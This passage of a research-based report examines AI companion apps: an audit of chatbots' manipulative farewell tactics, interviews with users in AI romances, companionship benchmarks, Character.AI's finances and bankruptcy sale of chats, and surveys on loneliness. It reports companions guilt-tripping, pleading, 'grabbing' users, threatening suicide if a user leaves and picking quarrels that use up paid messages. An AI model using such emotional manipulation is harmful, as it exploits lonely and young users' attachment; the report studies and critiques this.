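| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out: "I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint: "Grabs you by the arm" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond: "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
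| Premature exit: "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect: "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The audit's sixth category, in which the companion ignored the goodbye, was rare. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, so some replies must have counted under two tactics.

All five lines kept people longer than the neutral farewell. Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'* (2025) reports an up to 14-fold increase in the number of messages after the "one more thing" line. In absolute terms, that line added about three messages and 82 seconds. This could matter commercially if it happened to millions of users every night, but it is far from trapping anyone in a conversation.

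The "one more thing" line made participants curious, and anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five lines, but enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In 250 conversations the researchers read in which people kept writing, only about 15% of people reacted negatively, while 75% repeated that they were leaving. About 43% replied politely, and one reassured the pleading chatbot, "You have been more than enough." Heyselaar's 2022 study found no evidence of politeness toward a desktop tutor, but the two results are compatible because a program that begs someone to stay gives much stronger social cues than one that asks for a rating.

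Guilt had no detectable effect on how long people stayed. This is little evidence for or against the caregiving explanation of companion bonds, because 15 minutes is too short a time to come to feel responsible for a stranger. In a further experiment, the "one more thing" line worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, but both are very short compared with a three-year relationship. The participants also hadn't chosen to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and some may have been willing to keep chatting.

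#### The cost to the company

People who read exchanges that used restraint or emotional neglect were more inclined to quit the app and warn others about it, and more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The "one more thing" line had no clear effect on any of these, so the tactic that kept people in the conversation longest was also among the safest for the company. People may still be able to resist it, since curiosity keeps them in the conversation less when they perceive an intention to manipulate, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a more recent summary of the research.

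In the audit, the "one more thing" line made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. Emotional neglect was more common, even though it held people for the shortest time and put readers off. If companies had carefully tuned their companions' goodbyes with A/B tests, the "one more thing" line should have become common. The mixture looks more like a by-product of training and of how people write characters than a deliberate strategy. This is only a guess, because pleading may work much better on users who are already attached, and the companies could have measured that.

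### Sixteen relationships

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions for between a month and two years. The participants lived in seven countries, and nearly all were aged 18 to 25. Thirteen of them then chose screenshots from their chat histories in response to prompts about, for instance, a bedtime conversation. The screenshots preserve the chatbot's exact words, but the participants selected them, and some of the most dramatic lines come from what people recalled in interviews instead.

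One man told his companion he was tired of studying and asked how it was. It replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once he was busy or his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. A woman who used the app Maoxiang said her companion kept asking whether she really loved him and would not believe her when she swore she did. Another woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything".

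In the most alarming case, a companion on Character.AI threatened to kill itself if the user left. It had already insulted her and objected to the dress she wanted to wear to a party. Another user had created the companion and based it on a character with a mental illness from a book she had not read. The model was therefore probably playing its assigned part. Character.AI provided the service and evidently failed to stop this behavior, but the threat is poor evidence that anyone at the company wanted companions to act this way.

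A user of BIMOBIMO described a closer connection between a companion's behaviour and its company's income. Her AI boyfriend would get angry and block her, and she had to win him back. The app limited free messages each day, and she said arguments used them up very quickly, after which she had to pay. Her account doesn't establish whether BIMOBIMO designed the quarrels for this purpose. The company could easily answer that question by comparing how often companions start arguments with paying and non-paying users.

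Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning designs that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships for the product's benefit. They conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. In the logs, companions on many different services do try to hold on to users, but six of the 16 participants had their relationships with general-purpose assistants. The companion that expressed worry about a student abandoning it was ChatGPT, whose maker says it does not aim to maximise time spent. That companion also described its own smiles and hugs, so it was probably playing a girlfriend at the user's request. It may have been imitating the insecure lovers common in fiction, which a free companion run by a charity might also do.

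The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom had posted publicly about their relationships, so it cannot show how common any of this is. Not everyone objected. One man's family didn't accept his autism, and his companion claimed to have had similar family trouble. He thought the help with his mental health was worth the $40 he paid. Ten of the 16 relationships were ongoing at the time of the study.

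### Testing general-purpose assistants

An audit of an assistant such as Claude can test the model directly, without going through the app. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is a benchmark for this, a fixed set of messages that anyone can send to different models. It draws on recurring themes identified in 53 detailed posts about companionship from a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, such as giving the chatbot a name, grieving, or preferring it to people. Three language models wrote messages on these themes, and 368 of those messages make up the benchmark.

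A reply can reinforce companionship, maintain boundaries, do both, or do neither. It counts as reinforcing companionship if it claims human feelings, agrees uncritically, tries to prolong the chat, or suggests that the AI is better than other people. It counts as maintaining boundaries if it reminds the user that the chatbot is a program or advises them to turn to friends or a professional. In one test message, the user says that the chatbot is the only one who truly understands them. OpenAI's o3-mini replied that it was there anytime, but also that the user deserved support from people around them. Claude said it was glad to be helpful and encouraged the user to nurture human relationships.

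Kaffee and colleagues tested these two models along with Google's Gemma-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, and found that reinforcing behaviour was much more common than boundary-setting in all four. Companion-like replies therefore also occur outside products that charge for companionship. The scoring is rather strict, however, since a follow-up question can count as an attempt to retain the user, though a good listener would ask one too. *CompanionBench* (2026), a newer benchmark in Chinese and English, is designed to separate warmth from substance, so that a model does not score well for sympathy when it should have challenged the user.

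INTIMA's messages also have no earlier conversation behind them, whereas somebody who tells a chatbot "I love you" has usually talked to it before. In *Beyond Small Talk* (October 2026), Kwok, Ning and colleagues used INTIMA and two similar benchmarks to test whether that history matters. A language model played 42 invented people, each with a topic such as work or family and an emotional vulnerability such as shame. The researchers varied how much these people had confided earlier but kept the latest message equally personal. For example, two users might make the same harmless remark about a design sketch, one after small talk and the other after admitting to feeling like a fraud.

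Earlier conversation could change the models' replies, especially whether they accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The amount of intimate conversation seemed to matter more than its order or any single confession. Most of the differences were still detectable, though smaller, four turns after the user returned to harmless topics. Kwok and colleagues also compared eight models with the human supporters in an existing collection of emotional support conversations. On several behaviours, the models differed from the humans most consistently when users became less open (which a person might take as a hint to give them space), not when they confided.

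These results come from simulated users, and three other language models judged the replies. Still, they give reason to doubt that a single message, or the four exchanges in the farewell audit, can show how a companion treats somebody who has confided in it for months. *CompanionBench* acknowledges that even 20 turns are too few to reach that depth. *RealCompanion* (2026) makes available every message that ten people sent to an AI companion over months. Ten people are too few to represent users in general, but their conversations were not scripted.

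## Business records: who sells companionship and how it pays

A companion app's maker gains from persuading a user to stay longer only if the extra time, or the habit of coming back, brings in money. Analytics firms estimate what people spend on hundreds of apps through Apple's and Google's app stores, but these estimates include only part of the apps' income and none of their costs. Bankruptcy filings cover a single company, but they include costs, and an executive swears to them. According to Character.AI's filings, the company was losing millions of dollars a month on a product people used for two hours a day.

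### Many apps, few large earners

Rauh and colleagues cite 16 companion apps in 2022, 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, but these figures probably mix two kinds of count. The analytics firm Appfigures arrived at 337 by counting active apps that were earning money. According to BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025), a repost of a TechCrunch article, 128 of these apps came out in 2025. The other 209 must be older, so 86 can only have been the total in 2024 if more than 120 apps launched later that year. The two earlier figures may be the number of new apps in each year. Appfigures also left out apps that had launched since 2022 and then disappeared, which could understate the number of apps in the early years.

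*Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem* (Brigham, Qin and Kohno, 2026) gives the newest count, 489 apps. It uses its own list, compiled from the two app stores, so the difference between 489 and the earlier count of 337 doesn't measure growth.

Some of these providers are tiny. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a solo developer called Campo, who launched a chatbot platform in March with no existing community. By the time of the interview, the platform had nearly 400 users and brought in about $100 a month.

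Appfigures estimated that people spent $82 million on companion apps in the first half of 2025, 64% more than a year earlier. Revenue per download rose from $0.52 in 2024 to $1.18. This ratio can rise even if new users pay no more than before, because someone who downloaded an app in 2023 and still subscribes adds to 2025 revenue but not to 2025 downloads.

The top 10% of apps earned 89% of the revenue. If that share applied to the first half of 2025, about 34 apps earned an average of $2.1 million each in those six months, and the other 300 or so earned about $30,000 each. Many companion apps are therefore hardly businesses, and the number of apps is a poor guide to how many companies can afford to run A/B tests on their users.

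The analytics firm Sensor Tower more recently estimated that companion apps earned $150 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as in the first quarter of 2023 (Ma, 2026, *State of AI Apps 2026*). Their revenue grew much faster than their number of users. But revenue from all generative AI apps rose more than 32-fold over the same three years, to $1.9 billion. Companion apps' share of the total must therefore have fallen from roughly a fifth to 8%, mostly because of ChatGPT, which earned nearly $1.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

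Companion apps were the fastest-growing kind of generative AI app in early 2026, with revenue up about 30% on the previous quarter, according to DigitalToday (2026). PolyBuzz and Chai earned the most, followed by Zeta, a South Korean app for creating characters and continuing stories with them. Among the commercial apps in De Freitas and colleagues' audit, PolyBuzz had the most manipulative goodbyes and Chai the fewest, so a company can evidently be near the top of this market without relying heavily on them.

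Sensor Tower's revenue figures for companion apps cover only purchases inside mobile apps. They leave out advertising, website payments, and what people pay for general-purpose assistants they use for companionship. The missing revenue can be large, since advertising made up nearly half of Character.AI's revenue by August 2026.

### What each way of charging rewards

Replika still relies on subscriptions. *What's on Your Mind?* (2026) lists Replika's July 2026 prices as ranging from $19.99 for a month to $299.99 for life. Monthly plans give the company a financial reason to keep people subscribed, whereas lifetime customers have already paid. A monthly subscriber has paid more than the lifetime price by the sixteenth month, so the lifetime plan is a good deal for the company if most subscribers would otherwise leave sooner, or if the company needs the cash now.

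A subscription also limits what one person can spend, while in-app currency does not. Selling currency rewards a company for repeatedly making the user want some small thing immediately, such as a gift for the character or another picture. Linky goes further than most by including slot-machine games. Indicator's *AI companion apps are a nonconsensual nightmare* cites a Sensor Tower estimate that Linky's developers made $700,000 from in-app purchases in one month.

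Advertising earns money from people who would never subscribe, and there may be many of them among companion app users because the users are young. According to figures cited by Public Citizen, an American campaign group, 65% are between 18 and 24. Where a company places its ads affects which behaviour it has reason to encourage. HiWaifu plays an ad at the start of each chat, so ten short chats with ten characters bring in ten times as much as one long chat, which gives the company a reason to encourage browsing. If ads appear during a conversation, the company has a reason to make the conversation longer.

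Companies can also charge for features such as voice calls, generated pictures and erotic content. Of 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined closely, 19 could generate images and nine could generate explicit ones. If the free version leaves out something the user wants, the company gains when the character keeps hinting at it. Companies that charge for romance therefore have an incentive to make characters flirt with users who came for a friend, and those that charge for memory have an incentive to make forgetfulness noticeable.

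Licensing is different because the money comes from another company. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founder, Noam Shazeer, while the app kept running. Such a deal pays a company for building models that others want and employing people who can build them. It does not directly reward keeping lonely users in the app, although a large audience may help attract a buyer.

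### What Character.AI earned and spent per user

Colin Adams, Character.AI's chief executive, set out the company's finances in a sworn declaration on 13 October 2026. Rijo's *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (2026) reports that the platform had about 12 million monthly users and that active users averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. Revenue in August was $5.3 million, and the company had an operating loss of $8–9 million a month. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) adds that the company spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August.

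Dividing these sums by 12 million users gives a rough picture of what one user was worth.

| Per month | Whole company | Per monthly user |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions, August | $2.8 million | $0.23 |
| Advertising, August | $2.5 million | $0.21 |
| Total revenue, August | $5.3 million | $0.44 |
| Computing, average for January to August | $7.0 million | $0.58 |
| All operating costs, implied by the loss | $13.3–14.3 million | $1.11–1.19 |

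Computing alone cost more per user than the average user brought in. Even if computing had been free, the company would have fallen slightly short of breaking even, because its other costs, including staff, came to roughly $6–7 million a month. The table combines one month's revenue with an eight-month average for computing costs, so the exact gap is uncertain.

Revenue also differed greatly between users, which the averages don't show. Adams did not say how many users subscribed, but if each subscriber paid $10 a month, about 280,000 people would account for all the subscription revenue. That is just over 2% of monthly users. The rest would have brought in only advertising revenue.

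If all 12 million people had used the platform for two hours every day, the company would have earned about 0.7 cents per hour of use and spent about 1 cent on computing. Many monthly users surely didn't open it every day, so both amounts were probably higher, but the ratio would be the same. Advertising covered only a little over a third of the computing bill, so an extra hour of chat with somebody who never subscribed probably lost money on average, unless much of the computing was for something other than replies, such as training new models.

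Character.AI had heavy use but no profit, which complicates Muldoon and Parke's claim that companion companies profit from prolonging use. But losses can strengthen the incentive they describe, because a company short of money has more reason to look for new ways to charge. Character.AI introduced in-app advertising in mid-2025, and monthly revenue from it rose from $0.5 million that July to $2.5 million 13 months later. Subscription revenue had grown more than fourfold since January 2024, which the company attributed partly to more marketing.

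The two-hour average may be out of date or inflated. Character.AI began restricting open-ended chats for users under 18 in October 2025 and eventually ended them. Rijo notes that the declaration does not specify whether its figures for users and time spent predate that change. A company looking for a buyer also has a reason to present its audience as devoted.

### Bankruptcy and auction

Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, after it raised $150 million. On 12 October 2026 it filed for US Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

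Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blames its bankruptcy on high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." Families had sued over harm to teenagers, and the company had settled several of these cases in January. Rijo reports that the lawsuits and regulators also deterred investors. Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without the legal trouble. Koebler adds that the company had already made its product worse while trying to cut costs.

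Koebler's title goes further than this evidence supports. Character.AI had a huge number of non-paying users and unusually high legal costs. A smaller app with mostly paying users could have different finances, and neither PolyBuzz nor Chai has had to account for its costs in bankruptcy court. The filings do show that a company can hold people's attention for hours, and win the lasting affection of some of them, without being a sound business.

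As part of the sale, Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. The platform's new owner can use the same technology. Disney would not get the app or the chat histories. Disney had sent Character.AI a letter in 2025 demanding that it stop using Disney characters. Disney had also hired Character.AI's previous chief executive before the bankruptcy filing.

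Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the opening bidder for the app on 14 November, a day after the company was formed in Delaware. Rijo's *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (2026) lists the AI models, the app, accounts with advertising networks and users' chats among the assets the bidder would receive. Harrison Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) reports that Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge made it disclose the name. The backer was Octave Advisors, an investment firm in New York.

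News reports give several prices for the sale of Character.ai, partly because they describe different stages and assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) makes it possible to reconcile them.

| Reported price | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening offer for the platform in November |
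| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid at the December auction |
| Over $32 million | The same winning bid, including non-cash items |
| $20 million | Disney's separate licence and claims |

The two winning bids total $44.7 million in cash, less than the company's debts. The cash price for the platform is about $2 per monthly user. Character.AI takes about five months to collect that much revenue per user and about two months to spend that much per user.

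As of 5 December 2026, neither sale is final. The court first scheduled the hearing for 3 and 4 December (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026), then moved it to 7 and 8 December. The company expects to complete both deals around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, a second bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the platform. Character.AI warned in *An Update on Character.ai* that it would close the platform if nobody made a suitable bid. Some users would grieve for the companions they lost if it closed.

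### Who gets the conversations

State attorneys general count more than 21 million American accounts whose chat histories could be sold, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. In a court motion, the company put its current and past users worldwide at about 163 million. People told these characters things they might have told a therapist or a lover. A buyer could use the records to keep a character consistent, train a model or predict what someone will buy.

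In October the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquires Character.AI and its data. The company's standard contract for bidders contained none of them, according to Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026). Under the contract, objections and investigations by attorneys general would also not count as a material adverse effect on the company. In November, 42 attorneys general objected to the sale. They argued that the buyer should have to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises, and that the court should protect sensitive conversations from unrestricted transfer or resale.

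However, Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the agreement Smirks and Pangs signed on 16 November required a court order allowing the company to transfer chats without asking users again, and that the existing privacy promises would end when the sale closed.

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that the deal is a sale of data to a data buyer. It says that user information will transfer only so that the service can continue, that accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer, and that the buyer is committed to high standards of privacy. Excluding minors would answer one of the main objections if the company can identify them, but some teenagers presumably gave a false age when they signed up. For adults, a commitment in a press release gives much weaker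 protection than a condition in the judge's order, and the judge has not yet decided what the order will contain.

### Competitors that can afford to lose money

A large technology company can offer companions that don't cover their own costs. Meta's characters can help keep people on services such as Instagram, which already earn money from advertising. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added animated companions to its Grok chatbot in July 2025, including an anime girl and a sarcastic fox. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) notes that they were available to subscribers to Grok or X Premium, the paid version of Musk's social network. A companion that persuades people to keep subscribing can be worthwhile for the company even if nobody pays for it separately.

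ChatGPT and other general assistants compete with companion apps for users, though they aren't marketed as companions. They have memory and adjustable personalities, and someone who already pays for one to help with work can also talk to it for company at no extra charge. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had nearly a billion active mobile users in March 2026. If 1% of them used it mainly for company, that group would be almost as large as Character.AI's monthly audience. Providers of these assistants don't depend on attachment for their income, but they may benefit when attached users keep their subscriptions.

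Revenue per download rose while the number of companion apps was growing, so there is no sign that competition has reduced what the apps collect as a group. People who are attached to a particular character may not compare prices. Newcomers still offer a lot for free. *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), a Chinese market report, describes Dootchi, a role-playing app funded by advertising and subscriptions that passed four million downloads within three months.

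Competition may do more to weaken safeguards. According to the same report, Dootchi appeals to users partly because its conversations are relatively unrestricted. An app may lose users to less strict competitors if it introduces strict age checks or refuses certain role-play, and The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found many platforms that required only a ticked box as proof of age. One popular bot it found played a character looking for a "perfect suicide partner". Nobody has shown how many teenagers moved to such platforms after losing access to Character.AI's open-ended chats. Larger companies may adopt stricter rules because they have more to lose from a scandal, but those rules don't protect users who choose a small app to avoid them.

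Users can easily download a rival app but have trouble taking their companion with them. Character.AI users can export their data and could paste parts of a saved chat history into another chatbot, as some ChatGPT users do with their memory documents. The persona may be harder to copy if another user wrote it and kept the full description private. Appearance is easier to copy, since 14 of the 30 apps that Brigham and colleagues examined let users upload a picture of a real person to base the companion on, and would presumably accept a picture of an old companion too. But the company owns the model that generated the companion's replies. Smirks and Pangs would receive Character.AI's models together with its characters and chat histories, so it could move a companion far more completely than a user can.

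## Surveys, chat logs and long-term panels of users

Business records show how much time and money people spend on AI companions, but not who these people are or how they are doing. To find out, researchers use surveys, conversations that users agree to share, and panels, in which the same people answer questions several times. Survey estimates of how many people use chatbots for company range from 4% to 72%, mostly because their questions cover different things.

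### How many people use chatbots for company

The highest estimate comes from *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a survey of 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on technology. The non-profit reported that 72% had used an AI companion and 52% did so at least a few times a month.

The survey defined companions broadly, as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (quoted in Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks*, 2025). Respondents could count role-play with characters from a favourite show, and ChatGPT or Claude if they used them as companions. They were supposed to leave out homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions. The 72% would therefore include a teenager who.once joked with a cartoon character as well as one who confides in Replika every night. Only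 12% in the same survey had turned to companions for emotional support. Among those who had used companions, 34% had felt uncomfortable with something the chatbot said or did.

Common Sense Media (2026) has since surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and found that 86% use AI, nearly a quarter of them every day. These figures cover every kind of use, so they don't show that companionship has grown since 2025. Common Sense Media's *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026) adds that some children now confide in AI. According to SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026), the children were invited through their parents, which might have made some less willing to admit to having a chatbot girlfriend.

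Narrower questions produce much lower figures. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent American surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% used them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. In one British survey, 33% of people had used AI for company or emotional support. Someone who asks ChatGPT how to answer a rude message has asked for advice but would probably not call it companionship.

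### Why chat logs give smaller numbers

Emotional conversations and companionship make up a small share of chatbot use in two companies' logs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that 2.9% of conversations with Claude were about emotional matters, including advice and coaching, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. In a study of ChatGPT from the same year, OpenAI classified 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. By contrast, a Harvard Business Review article cited in *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) ranked therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI.

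| What researchers counted | Where | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People who had ever used a companion, broadly defined | American teenagers | 72% |
| People who use chatbots for emotional support or advice | American teenagers | 12% |
| People who use chatbots for emotional support or advice | American adults | 10% |
| People who use chatbots for companionship | American adults | 4% |
| Conversations about emotional matters | Claude | 2.9% |
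| Conversations for companionship or role-play | Claude | under 0.5% |

Surveys count people and logs count messages or conversations, so they can give different figures for the same behaviour and both be right. Suppose 100 people each send a chatbot 100 messages in a month. Ten of them send five messages each about a break-up, and an eleventh uses the chatbot only for company. A survey would show that 11% of users had turned to it for company or support, while the logs would show that 150 of the 10,000 messages, or 1.5%, were of this kind.

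Logs from assistants also leave out Replika and Character.AI, where companionship should be far more common. Software that sorts conversations by topic can miss a relationship. If a woman asks her ChatGPT "husband" what to cook tonight, it may well classify that as a request for recipes.

Averages across all users are also a poor guide to the heaviest ones. *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes two studies by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, one of which analysed real ChatGPT use on a large scale. According to Nguyen and colleagues' summary of research on logs of such use, emotional conversations are uncommon overall but concentrated among a small number of users.

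### What Character.AI users said and what they typed

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared surveys and chat logs from the same people. The researchers recruited 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), 244 of them also shared their chat histories. The preprint analyses 237 of these histories, with nearly 465,000 messages. The study has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

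When participants had to choose one main reason for using the chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when they described their relationship with their most-used chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Among those who had given another main reason, 46.8% used such terms.

The two answers are compatible, since someone can open the app for fun and come to think of a character as a friend. "Friend" might also describe the character's role in a story, as when a user plays a detective and the chatbot plays his loyal partner. Neither answer establishes attachment, a term whose meaning researchers dispute. The study included only people who had talked to at least three different chatbots, so it excluded anyone devoted to a single one.

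In the chat histories, 80.3% of sessions involved seeking emotional or social support, 68% included romantic or intimate role-play, and 30.7% included dark or taboo role-play. Zhang and colleagues report that 92.9% of the people who shared their chats had at least one companionship conversation. They also report that 47.8% of those who had not named companionship as their main reason for using the chatbot had such a conversation, which is hard to reconcile with 92.9% overall. Participants also chose which conversations to share.

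Fiction complicates any such count, because "I can't live without you" may be a line of dialogue that doesn't reflect the user's own feelings. Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations from other Character.AI and Replika users and removed 41 of 155 transcripts because they consisted entirely of storytelling.

#### Companionship and wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots scored 0.48 lower than others who used them just as intensively, almost the same as the 0.47 gap between single people and people in relationships. Wellbeing was also lower among people whose descriptions or chat histories suggested companionship.

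In general, people who used chatbots more intensively tended to have higher wellbeing. The intensity score included emotional connection and how far chatbots had become part of daily life, as well as time spent and the number of chatbots used. Among people who came mainly for companionship, the positive link almost disappeared, but more intensive use was not clearly linked to lower wellbeing either.

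The results for self-disclosure, or how willing people were to reveal personal matters, are more worrying. Confiding in other people usually goes with better wellbeing. Among those who came to Character.AI for companionship, greater willingness to confide in chatbots went with lower wellbeing, while among everyone else it went with slightly higher wellbeing. But this contrast rests on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI. The contrast was not clear when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship from people's descriptions instead.

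Emotional distress came up in 60.8% of the most personal conversations, and suicidal thoughts in 18%. These figures suggest that the chatbot may not be causing harm, since people in serious trouble have more to confide and many were presumably unhappy before they opened the app. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single survey cannot establish whether the unhappiness or the chatbot use came first.

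#### People with few friends

People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and more willing to disclose personal matters to them. The difference in naming companionship was small, about three percentage points for a typical difference in network size, and it was weaker or absent in the other two measures of companionship.

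Zhang and colleagues found that the wellbeing gap between companionship users and others was about the same whatever the size of their social network. If companions made up for missing friends, companionship use should look more favourable among people with few friends, and they found no sign of this. Isolated people also did not seem to fare especially badly with companions, so the survey gives little support to Stanford HAI's headline about vulnerable users.

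In one result, however, intensive use was most strongly linked to higher wellbeing among people with small social networks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that intensive use may weaken the benefits of having friends, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots most helped people who already had few friends.

### Bonds that began with ordinary use

Many people who now have an AI partner were not looking for one, and neither was "Vera", who grew close to Claude. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed posts from a Reddit community of that name and found both intentional and unintentional relationships.

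*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) used a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who talked to AI for social purposes. About 75% named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini as their companion, and 20% named a dedicated companion app. Far more people use ChatGPT than Replika, so this doesn't mean that the typical ChatGPT user is more likely to form a bond than the typical Replika user.

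People may also relate to a new chatbot as they do to one they already use. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first participants saw it differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge. This complicates the idea that a companion is irreplaceable. However, participants did not have to give up their own companions, and people can see two chatbots as similar without being equally attached to both.

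Online communities are a convenient place to study these bonds, but many of their posts are about other things. For *Me and My Bot*, Fabes (2026) collected 5,504 posts from Reddit communities about AI companions, using search terms such as "soulmate" and "can't live without", but only 45% of the posts concerned the writer's relationship with their own chatbot. Posts about chatbots in general were mostly about technical problems and other practical matters. Of the posts about the writer's own relationship, 33% expressed positive feelings, 18% negative and 16% mixed, while the rest expressed no emotion.

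### Following the same people for a year

A single survey may show that lonely people use chatbots more, but it can't show whether loneliness led to chatbot use or the reverse. In a panel, researchers can check whether a rise in one tends to come before a rise in the other. They can also account for how lonely each person was at the start.

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia, with an average age of 40. Every four months for a year, participants reported how often they had used chatbots for social purposes and how emotionally isolated they felt (Hedrih, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 2026). In each round, 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially, a category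 that included asking for advice on life decisions.

People who felt more isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and heavier users tended to feel more isolated four months later. These effects could form a loop in which a lonely person turns to a chatbot, becomes lonelier and uses it more.

Folk and Dunn's evidence that isolation predicts later chatbot use is stronger than their evidence that chatbot use predicts later isolation. Both links appeared when they measured isolation with a single question. When they used a broader measure of how connected people felt to others, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected later.

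In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that social connection is a more stable trait, so a modest habit would be unlikely to change it within months. That is plausible, but the result for isolation may also be partly due to chance, since researchers who explore several measures are more likely to find a link in one of them. Folk and Dunn describe the analysis as exploratory and urge caution.

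A panel cannot rule out a third cause that develops over the same months. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as moving house, breaking up or becoming a parent, but some troubles have no clear date. A depression that builds slowly might lead somebody to chat with a bot in spring and feel cut off from friends by summer, even if the bot had no effect. Only 979 of the 2,149 participants answered all four surveys, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

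#### Chatbots and time with other people

Folk and Dunn's participants were ordinary adults, most of whom did not use chatbots socially. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed people who already used Character.AI. They surveyed 1,182 users and reached 439 of them again about a year later.

Of these 439 people, 108 had stopped using chatbots. People who used them intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, but those who had come mainly for companionship were no more likely to continue than anyone else. This casts some doubt on the idea that companionship keeps customers, though the study has no follow-up data on the 743 people who didn't return for the second survey.

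Relationships tended to become more personal among the 331 who continued. At the start, 173 described their chatbots in terms of companionship, and a year later 217 did. People who used chatbots intensively at first later used them more for companionship and disclosed more to them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether chatbots displace human contact. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower wellbeing. The researchers conclude that reduced human contact largely explains the link between continued chatbot use and lower wellbeing.

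This conclusion is stronger than the design allows. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether anyone's social life had shrunk. On this question, the panel is hardly better than a single survey. A man who moved to a new city between the surveys might see fewer people, talk to chatbots more and feel worse, all because of the move.

The estimated effect was also very small. A user one standard deviation above average in intensity would have wellbeing about 0.02 standard deviations lower through reduced contact with people. Intensity at the start had no detectable direct link with wellbeing a year later.

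The people who returned had also been less happy at the start than those who didn't, had used chatbots less intensively and were more often single. The researchers adjusted for such differences statistically, but they could adjust only for those they had measured. Most of the people who dropped out were no longer active on the website where they had been recruited, which is less likely to bias the results than if they had become too unwell to answer.

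### What users say they gain

In the survey of 1,006 student Replika users, 90% of whom reported loneliness, 30 said that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) cites this survey as evidence that Replika helped with some users' suicidal thoughts.

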